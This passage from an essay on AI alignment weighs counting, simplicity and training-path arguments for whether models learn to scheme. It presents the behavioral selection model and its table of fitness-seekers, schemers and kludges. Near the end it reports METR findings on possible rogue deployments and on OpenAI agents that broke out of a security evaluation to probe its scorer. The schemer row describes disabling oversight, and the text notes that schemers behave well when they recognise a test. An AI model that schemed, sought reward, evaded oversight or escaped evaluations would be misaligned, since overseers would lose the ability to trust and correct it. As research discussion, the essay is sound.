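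Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment they cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 sums are wrong on most of the others, yet the network generalised. Limits on what networks can represent don't explain this result, because other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks are often close to those of networks that generalise.

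This is a strong objection to counting possible functions without weighting them. The small-network results also support it, since training selects memorisation when there is too little data, and the number of possible functions doesn't predict how much data is needed for that to change. The objection is weaker as an argument that scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but refuting one argument for scheming doesn't provide evidence against it, so their estimate depends on their further claims about what training favours.

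Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended a weighted version of the argument. If *n* bits specify a model and a behaviour fixes ℓ of them, then 2^(*n*−ℓ) of the 2^*n* possible settings produce that behaviour, a share of 2^−ℓ. A behaviour that fixes 5 bits has 128 times as many settings as one that fixes 12. Counting settings is therefore the same as preferring short descriptions, and it predicts that networks will generalise whenever the general rule is shorter than a table of answers.

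The weighted version avoids the absurd conclusion, but its prediction now depends on description lengths, which vary with the description language and which nobody has measured for goals. One commenter asked what the counting still contributes once the weights determine the result.

The coin agents, which also came up in this exchange, learned to reach the coin even though countless strange goals would fit levels with a few randomly placed coins. Another commenter answered that these agents could not scheme. For a model that can scheme, every long-term goal fits the training data, so adding varied examples would not remove the wrong goals in the same way.

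### Simplicity and the path of training

A related argument is that schemers can have simpler goals, since many different goals can lead to scheming. Carlsmith accepts this but thinks the advantage is small. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most a millionth of the model. Any capable model also needs to represent what its trainers want, whatever its own goal is. A simpler goal therefore saves only the difference between making one stored concept guide behaviour and making another do so.

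A scheming model also has to reason from a distant goal back to the current task and look for chances to act on that goal. Carlsmith guesses that this extra work outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it is no longer being tested. The evidence from small networks supports this argument only weakly, because predictions based on the same tendency picked the wrong rule for many of the bracket networks.

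Counting and simplicity both compare finished models and ignore how training reaches them. In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith objected that it leaves out two arguments about the path:

- **A proxy goal comes first.** The model acquires a long-term goal that happens to go with good performance. Once it understands that it is in training, that goal gives it a reason to perform well, whether or not the goal matches what the trainers wanted.
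- **The nearest goal wins.** When the model first understands its situation, its goal earns less than the maximum reward. Training then makes whatever nearby change raises the reward most easily. If goals that lead to scheming are common, one of them may be nearer than the intended goal.

Both have weak points. Gradient descent works in small steps, each of which would have to improve performance, and early training has probably already brought the model close to the intended goal or to reward. Path arguments still deserve attention, because the starting point and the speed of learning often decided the outcome in the sorting, induction-head and permutation experiments. But while researchers have offered equations for how fast some circuits develop, nobody in this debate has done so for goals.

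### Motives that cause their own selection

In 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which uses causal reasoning instead of a count to predict which cognitive patterns are most likely to influence a deployed model. A cognitive pattern is any part of a model's processing that drives its actions. Actions taken during training affect which patterns training strengthens, so the model favors patterns whose actions cause training to select them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post, describes three kinds of patterns that do this well.

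| Pattern | Why it performs well in training | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It aims at reward, or at being selected | Pursues high scores, by new means if they become available |
| Schemer | Being selected gives it power to use for a long-term goal | Tries to gain power, for example by disabling oversight |
| Kludge | It follows many separate proxies that worked on the training tasks | Repeats familiar tricks, and is unlikely to carry out unprecedented plans well |

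Suppose a coding task rewards any program that passes a few known tests. All three patterns would produce a program that just returns the expected answers. They score equally on the model's own criterion, so it rules out other patterns but can't choose among these three. Something else has to break the tie, such as which pattern is simplest or forms first, and those criteria have a mixed record in small networks.

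The post also names causes missing from the model. Reflection and deliberation may change a capable system's motives, and might even be their main source. Motives could also shift during deployment as AI systems exchange information and remember more.

### Evidence from current models

The independent evaluator METR has begun to study motives in models that developers use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that broke out of a security evaluation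 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how its scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

We would expect a fitness-seeker to take an interest in the scorer, but we would expect the same of a kludge if working out how scorers behave had often helped in training. The difference matters because, on a task with no scorer, the same agents might look for some other measure of success if they are fitness-seekers, or just do the task if they are kludges.

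Researchers would normally settle this with a test on which the candidates behave differently, such as the permeable wall. But a schemer that recognised the test would behave as its evaluators hoped, so good behaviour would be weak evidence against scheming. The small networks in this literature cannot do this, so results from them don't show how to correct for it. Researchers could examine the model's internals instead, but the disagreement over misalignment directions shows that this kind of evidence is unsettled even for models that aren't trying to hide anything.

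We can't tell from a single trained model whether another random seed would have led to a different solution. The coin agents behaved consistently across seeds, so the seed may matter less when one proxy is much easier to learn than the alternatives.

To predict which goal a model will learn, researchers would have to list the candidate goals and rank them before training, and the ranking would have to be correct across several runs. Emergent misalignment is the most practical case to try, because researchers can inspect the models, fine-tuning takes less compute than training a model from scratch, and they already have a narrow and a broad solution to rank.
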